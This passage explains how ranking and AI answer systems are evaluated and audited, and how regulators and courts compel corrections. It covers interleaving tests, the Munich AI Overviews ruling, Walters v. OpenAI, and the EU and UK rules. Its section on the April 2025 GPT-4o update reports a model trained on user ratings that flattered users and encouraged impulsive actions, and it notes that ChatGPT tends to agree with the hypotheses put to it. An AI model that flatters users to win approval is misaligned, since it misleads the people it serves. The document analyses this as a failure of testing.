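### Why recorded clicks favour the old ranking

Clicks recorded under an old ranking are a flawed test of a new one. The logs contain only results that the old ranking displayed. Users also tend to click a result because it is near the top, which is called position bias. In interview notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Pandu Nayak gave "currency conversion" as an example. The first link may be reasonable but no better than the second, yet Google's early click-rate signal kept such a link in first place.

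Suppose users look at the first result in 60% of searches and at the second in 30%. When they look at a page, they click it 40% of the time if it is page A and 50% of the time if it is page B.

| Order shown | Searches with a click on A | Searches with a click on B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 24% | 15% |
| B first | 12% | 30% |

Whichever page comes first gets more clicks, so each order appears to be correct. An operator that had always shown A first would conclude from its logs that moving B up was a mistake. If the operator showed each order half the time, A would get clicks in 18% of searches and B, the better page, in 22.5%.

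Clicks don't measure quality even after position bias is removed. According to Nayak, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to how well a search served the user.

### Split-user tests and interleaving

In an A/B test, the operator gives the corrected version to a random fraction of users and compares their behaviour with that of a similar group using the old version. The test covers current queries, including ones that nobody thought to put in a regression set, but it can be slow. At Airbnb, a test takes weeks because users typically travel only about twice a year and may search for days before booking (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*).

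Interleaving is faster. It merges the old and new rankings into one list and compares them by which items users choose. Airbnb's method takes the next unused item from each ranking. If the two items differ, it adds both as a pair. If they are the same, it adds the item once and credits neither ranking. A coin flip for each search decides which ranking goes first in every pair, so position bias cancels out on average. For example, if the old order is A, B, C, D, E, the new order is B, C, A, F, G, and the old ranking wins the flip, the merged list is A, B, C, D, F, E, G, and neither ranking gets credit for C.

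| Step | Next from old | Next from new | Added to the merged list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A (old), B (new) |
| 2 | C | C | C (neither) |
| 3 | D | F | D (old), F (new) |

The user sees A, B, C, D, F. Choosing B or F counts for the new ranking, A or D for the old one, and C for neither. The operator then compares how many users favoured each ranking, much as McNemar's test compares the numbers of fixed and broken results.

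Zhang and colleagues report that interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of a split-user test. When they deliberately moved a random listing to the top, interleaving detected the damage using one day's data from a fraction of users. Across 29 changes tested both ways, the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time. Some of the disagreements may be due to chance in the split-user tests, since most improvements to a mature system are small.

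Interleaving was misleading in one case, where a new ranking gave up a little booking appeal to serve a second goal. Users who saw only the new ranking booked as often as before, but users who saw a list merging both rankings preferred the old ranking's listings. For the same reason, interleaving would probably make a rule guaranteeing charities a minimum share of exposure look worse than it is. Airbnb's alternative is to show each user one ranking, calculate the other in the background, and check where it would have put the listing that the user booked.

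An operator can't merge two written answers in this way, but it can show them side by side and ask users which is better. Live tests of any kind are bad at detecting rare harms. If a change causes one dangerous answer in 100,000 queries, a test on 200,000 queries will contain about two, too few to affect an average. Users may not object to those two, since someone who asks how long to keep a dog off the lawn can't tell that 24 hours is wrong.

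### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff monitoring early use and feedback could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

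Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's offline test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

OpenAI's user test was poorly suited to detecting the model's sycophancy. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI also used such ratings to judge the test. If people reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will become more agreeable and then score well on a test that uses the same kind of ratings. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

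A regression set of prompts where agreeing is the wrong response would probably have caught the flattery. One prompt might come from a user who plans to quit a job in anger that afternoon. OpenAI could have run these prompts through the old and new versions and had people grade the replies. It was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for flattery. The test would have had to cover the complete update, because OpenAI believes the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial separately.

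Such a test would have helped only if a bad result could stop the release. At the time, OpenAI used its tests for problems such as hallucination mostly to track progress. It has since promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the user test looks good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. OpenAI published this account within a week of the withdrawal and left out the test scores, so outsiders can't check how clear the warning signs were.

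### How a fault comes back

A correction that passes every check can still fail months later. A model update can undo it if the engineers omit the contrasting pairs about "without" from the next round of training, or if the new model responds differently to an old instruction. New content can also undo it if another retailer publishes the wrong waiting time or new pages displace the good one. In Ning's experiment, the model received eight documents per question, and on average only 1.2 of them were the same after the index grew.

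Some corrections depend from the start on content that the system retrieves. Grok stopped accepting a fake image of burning ambulances as real after Full Fact published an article about it, and Grok's answer referred to that article. If Grok no longer retrieves the article, the error could return.

The way people use a system also changes. OpenAI says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more often than they had a year earlier, so a regression set drawn from old queries would have contained too few of these conversations.

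To detect a relapse, an auditor repeats the same queries at regular intervals, with the same settings and grading standard. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes an audit of this kind that put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that several chatbots dated England's last major football trophy correctly to 2025 on some days and wrongly to 2022 on others. DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

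With errors this irregular, one check before a correction and one after are not enough. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on 30% of days, two checks will show a false improvement 21% of the time and a false relapse just as often. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, ran 10,000 fixed queries three times, about five hours apart, so the index had little time to change. An auditor could use closely spaced runs like these to measure random variation, then subtract it from the difference between rounds months apart.

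The auditor should compare each round with the first round after the correction as well as with the previous round. Suppose every month 25 good results turn bad and 20 bad ones turn good. McNemar's statistic for one month is only 0.56, too small to raise concern, but after a year there are 60 more bad results. If a model judge does the grading, the auditor should also have the current judge regrade some saved answers from the first round, since an update to the judge could look like a change in the system.

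### Audits that returned to the same system

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study conducted with the BBC, retested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which the BBC had tested earlier. Journalists graded the assistants' answers to questions about the news. In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second, which used answers from May and June 2025.

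That is a large improvement, but the EBU had adapted the method and chosen questions to suit many countries. It also deliberately used the free versions of the assistants in the second round. The result therefore can't show how much the systems improved, or whether their operators responded to the BBC's criticism. Refusals fell from 3% to 0.5%, although the second figure covers all 22 broadcasters. An assistant that answers more of the hard questions has more chances to make mistakes.

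An average can also improve while a particular fault remains. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* describes a Washington State University study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses, ten times per hypothesis. Between 2024 and 2025, as the free model changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%. But ChatGPT still tended to agree with the hypotheses it was given, and in 2025 it recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported ones, up slightly from 13.6% in 2024.

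Feeds are harder to revisit because the auditor can't keep the content fixed. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months repeating earlier experiments with fake accounts. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were now about 10% similar, compared with 35% in one of the original studies. The strongest influence on TikTok's recommendations had also changed, from following creators to how long an account watched a video.

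The second change may not be real, because most of the likes and follows were missing from the account data that Mosnar and colleagues requested from TikTok, so the system may never have used them. The results also depended on the measure. In the location tests, American accounts that behaved identically had feeds that were 25% to 38% similar by one measure of hashtags and 80% to 90% similar by a looser one. The researchers also had to replace outdated topics and rebuild missing parts of the original code. An auditor who expects to repeat an audit should save the code, the settings and every recorded item, so that a later team can apply a new measure to the old data.

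Audit findings can go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning no more than a fifth of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. These classifications describe a trend across models, so an "expired" fault may still be strong in a particular model. Three findings had become stronger, including the finding that models adjust their praise to match the user's preferences.

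## How regulators, courts and affected people obtain corrections

An operator can correct a fault in its system whenever it chooses, but people harmed by the fault have to persuade or compel the operator to act. Suppose an AI Overview includes the false claim that a small lawn-care firm sells a banned weedkiller, because the system has confused the firm with a company of a similar name. The firm's owner wants the claim removed, and wants to know where it came from and whether it will come back. The table shows what each route to a correction can force an operator to do.

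| Route | Explanation | Correction of one result | Change to the system | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback form | No | No, the operator decides | No | Nobody outside the company |
| Correcting a web page | No | No, but it may lead to one | No | The complainant, by searching again |
| Data protection request | Partly, for data about a person | Yes, in principle | Rarely | A data protection authority |
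| Legal notice | No | Not by itself | No | The sender |
| Lawsuit | Sometimes, through evidence | Yes | Only indirectly | The winner, who must report breaches to the court |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, to regulators, and in outline to users | Rarely | Yes | Yearly auditors and the European Commission |
| UK rules for Google search | In outline | No, but Google must hear businesses' complaints | Yes | The competition authority, partly from Google's reports |

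### Feedback forms and source pages

The owner can start by clicking the thumbs-down button or the three-dot menu on the overview. Search Engine Roundtable quotes Google as saying it reviews such feedback to decide whether action is "needed or feasible", and passes aggregated feedback to its product teams. Google does not commit to a reply or a deadline in that description.

In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences* (2026), Google's Robby Stein says that when an answer mixes up two brands, staff treat it as a "loss" and look into why the system linked to a particular page. A common reason is that the page mentions the other brand. The brand's owner wants this explanation, but Google produces it for its own engineers.

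Google occasionally explains an answer in public, though a lawn-care firm is unlikely to get such an explanation. In July 2026 Katie Miller, an American political adviser, complained that an AI Overview treated people who wanted only a white doctor differently from people who wanted only a Black one. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Error*, Google replied on X that the response was "picking up particular web pages for this specific search".

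Press coverage can get an answer withdrawn. After the *Guardian* reported that AI Overviews gave misleading ranges for liver blood tests, Google stopped showing overviews for the queries involved, according to Liberal.gr's *Google*, but reworded queries such as "lft reference range" still produced them. Google declined to comment on individual removals and said its clinicians had found that much of the information was not inaccurate.

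Google also advises site owners on what to do when an answer misattributes their content. Its page *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* recommends practices that include correcting factual errors on their own pages and putting important information in text. This helps when the owner's page is the cause. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Shows A Site Is Offline Due To JS Content Delivery* describes an owner who found that Google's AI output described a working website as down. The owner guessed that a pop-up was the cause and removed it. John Mueller of Google examined the site and traced the statement to the way the site used JavaScript.

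Even the right correction can take time to take effect. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Troubleshooting On Blocking Content From AI Mode & AI Overviews* reports that, according to Google, recrawling a page can take several days to several months, although owners can request a new crawl.

The lawn-care firm may have nothing to correct, because the page about the banned weedkiller could be accurate about the other company. The owner could publish a page stating that the two firms are unrelated, and hope that the system retrieves it. Withdrawing from Google's AI features would be a mistake, because that excludes only the firm's own pages, and Google could still write about the firm using other sites' pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026) describes the setting for withdrawing, which is initially available only to UK sites and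 usually takes effect within one or two days.

### Data protection requests and legal notices

If the overview names the owner personally, EU data protection law offers a stronger route. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand that a company correct inaccurate data about them, and the company normally has a month to respond. They can also ask what data it holds about them and request any available information about the source. If the company refuses, they can complain to a data protection authority without hiring a lawyer. The regulation protects only people, so the owner's firm can't use it.

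A database entry is much easier to correct than what a language model has learned. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it couldn't correct the date and that a filter to block it would also block other information about the person. If an answer system retrieves web pages, its operator can also supply a correct page.

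The sender of a legal notice tells the operator what is wrong and demands that it stop. The notice has no force by itself, but it can establish when the operator learned of the problem. Under earlier rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a search engine became liable for the pages it listed only after someone had pointed out an obvious violation.

Removal on demand would be quicker, but people abuse it. Google removes pages from its results after complaints under American copyright law, and Search Engine Roundtable's *DMCA Takedowns Causing Havoc In Google Search* describes fraudulent complaints that got genuine journalism removed from the results. Pedro Dias, a search specialist quoted there, says restoring a page takes at least two weeks. A similar process for false statements would help the lawn-care firm, but a dishonest firm could also use it to hide accurate warnings about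 its products.

### Two publishers against Google in Munich

Two Munich publishers complained to Google before they went to court. When someone searched for their online shop, Verlagshaus24, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview Google displayed on 20 January 2026 began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps, ignored complaints and frequent changes of name. A second version six days later mentioned unexpected bills after supposed phone calls. Both versions cited a law firm's warning that concerned other companies and didn't mention the publishers.

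According to the judgment of Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), the publishers sent Google a complaint by lawyer's letter on 2 February, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, and directed the publishers to an online form. They submitted the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Meanwhile, an overview on 10 February had made much the same accusations. Later versions warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google told the court that machine learning had revised the text, which explains little about what went wrong.

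Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and so had the limited liability of a search engine. On 28 May the court rejected this argument and treated the overviews as Google's own statements, because they organised and evaluated the material in new words and, above all, connected the publishers with companies that the linked pages did not associate with them. The court also reasoned that only Google could influence the algorithms that produced the overviews. It added that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting the sites' owners, and that people can use the internet perfectly well without AI Overviews.

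Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a false statement doesn't become lawful because readers could disprove it with more research. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline that makes sense by itself, for which a publisher is liable even if the article is accurate. It added that an overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

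Another reason was that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the accusations. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false statement that took some investigation to disprove. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

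### What the order forces Google to do

The court issued an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the accusations. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000, or detention if Google doesn't pay. The case did not end when the original texts disappeared, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty, and its algorithms might produce the same claims again.

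The publishers needed saved copies of the overviews to win, because Google would not concede that the overviews had appeared. They submitted emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a results page. The court may still have overlooked part of the first overview. It refused to ban a claim that the publishers sold subscriptions dishonestly and pursued debts, because it found that neither overview contained the claim. But the first overview, reproduced in the judgment, ends by warning about a "known scheme" that does both. The court may have read this as a description of the scheme and not of the publishers, but it doesn't say so.

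The order doesn't require Google to explain the confusion or to stop the system from confusing other companies. Google could comply by not showing overviews in searches for the publishers' names. The publishers also have to detect any breach themselves. If a false claim appeared in 5% of searches, a publisher that ran 20 independent searches would have a 36% chance of missing it. The system rarely writes the same text twice, but German courts usually treat a reworded version of a banned statement as a breach.

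In a statement added to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google said the overwhelming majority of overviews provide accurate information and repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify". On 12 June it said it would appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to CNA's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* lists the injunction as in force, and the judgment allows the publishers to enforce it before any appeal is decided.

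Other German courts may disagree with the Munich court. In early June a Berlin court called AI answers a "new search result format" and held that the operator had no decisive influence over their content. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* reports that the case concerned trademarks. A perfume company had objected to answers that named its brands next to cheaper imitations, and those answers seem to have summarised the linked pages fairly accurately. The two outcomes are therefore compatible in practice, even though the courts disagree about who controls an AI answer.

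Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that Google could respond to a final defeat by removing AI Overviews in Germany, but that a chatbot company that did the same with its answers would have no product left. This seems too pessimistic, because the court considered limiting the duty to check an answer to cases where someone has complained. It didn't need to decide the point because the publishers had complained twice.

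### Why a similar claim failed in Georgia

American law makes such a case harder to win. When the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, it generated a false summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation in *Walters v. OpenAI*, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

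The court found that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the reply as fact. He had received warnings about ChatGPT's limits, and he soon established that the accusation was false. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages. He could not get punitive damages, partly because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction before suing.

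| | Munich publishers | Walters |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the statement | Anyone who ran the search | One journalist, who doubted it |
| What the claimant wanted | An order to stop | Damages |
| Proof of fault | Unnecessary | Necessary |
| Warnings about AI errors | Did not protect Google | Helped OpenAI |

Differences between the products may explain the courts' different treatment of warnings as much as differences in the law do. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, says the feature may provide inaccurate information, but the Munich court found no such warning in the text of the overview. An American claimant whose customers had left after reading a false overview would have a stronger case than Walters, especially if Google had ignored a request for correction. The claimant would still have to prove fault, which might require internal documents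 showing how Google had handled similar errors.

### What EU law requires of feeds and search engines

A court order about one company's name leaves other companies exposed to the same fault. The EU's Digital Services Act, which also gives researchers access to data, regulates how large services manage their ranking systems as a whole. Its main duties are:

- Platforms must state in their terms the main criteria by which they recommend content, and why some criteria count more than others (Article 27).
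- The largest platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user (Article 38).
- At least once a year, these large services must assess how they contribute to systemic risks, including through their ranking algorithms, and then take measures to reduce those risks (Articles 34 and 35).
- They must also pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year (Article 37).

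These duties give ordinary users only a general explanation. A platform can truthfully state that its feed depends on likes, watch time and accounts followed without telling anyone why a particular post came first. Users are entitled to specific reasons if the platform demotes their post because it considers the post illegal or against its rules, but not if the post ranks low because a model predicts that few people will like it.

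The audits can lead to changes in the system. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must include recommendations unless the opinion is "positive". The company then has a month to report how it will carry out the recommendations, or to justify refusing and propose an alternative. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may leave out confidential information.

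The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The Act limits this conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result and by excluding firms that have recently sold the company related services. The auditor's methods may be a bigger weakness. An auditor who reads policies and interviews engineers can confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its recommender, but not that the feed behaves as the company describes. The Commission's rules for these audits allow experiments on algorithms. For example, if a platform said its "not interested" button reduced similar posts, the auditor could press the button on half of a set of matched test accounts and compare the feeds.

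A positive opinion also means only that the company has met its legal duties. One of those duties is to assess and reduce risks, and a company can do that while its feed still promotes a good deal of hostile content.

### What the Commission can compel

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can order a large platform or search engine to give it access to algorithms and explain them, a power the Act does not give affected individuals. In January 2025, the Commission told X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and to preserve documents about future changes. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach and accept binding commitments to change a service.

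On 26 January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to cover whether the company had properly assessed the risks of its recommender, including its planned switch to one based on Grok. On 6 February it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, broke the Act. The Commission said TikTok would need to change the basic design of its service, for example by adapting the recommender and phasing out endless scrolling. TikTok had the right to reply before the Commission made a decision.

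The Commission has much greater powers than a court in a defamation case, but it is slow. It opened its proceedings against X in December 2023 and added the new questions about the recommender more than two years later. By then X was replacing the system the Commission had first investigated.

### UK requirements for Google search

In 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA impose rules on Google without first finding that the company has broken the law. The CMA introduced several such rules in June 2026.

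The fair ranking rule requires Google to use objective and non-discriminatory criteria to rank ordinary search results, including those in AI Overviews but not advertisements. Google must also be more open about how its rankings work, warn businesses before significant changes and set up a process for their complaints. It has six months from 17 June to comply (Biçer, 2026, *UK forces Google to open up search data and make rankings fairer*). Google says its rankings are already fair and transparent. The rule doesn't make the ranking algorithm public (Search Engine Journal, *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes*).

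The lawn-care firm could use the complaints process if Google's own shopping service always appeared above it for no good reason. The process is less suited to correcting a false statement about the firm, since Google could apply the same objective criteria to every company and still confuse two of them. "Objective" is also a weak standard for a learned model, since a signal can have position bias even if it is calculated with the same formula for every page.

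A separate rule requires Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI features and out of the fine-tuning of its models, and to credit the content it does use with clear links. These links could make it easier to trace an error to a page, but the rule doesn't require that the page support the sentence next to the link. Xu and colleagues found that about 11% of the claims they checked lacked proper support, even though the overviews cited sources.

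American publishers have not obtained comparable rules through competition law. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge dismissed Penske Media's and Chegg's antitrust complaints about AI Overviews, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Wants AI Content Fact-Checked, Gemini UTM Tags* reports. He wrote that antitrust law could not replace action by lawmakers on economic upheaval from new technology.

The CMA will monitor the fair ranking rule through regular reporting. For the publisher rule, Google must publish reports supported by data every six months in the first year. Google's reports can show that it has opened a complaints process and how many complaints it received, but someone has to collect results independently to find out whether the rankings are fair. The duty to announce significant changes should help, because auditors who know the date of a change in advance can run the same queries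 just before and after it.
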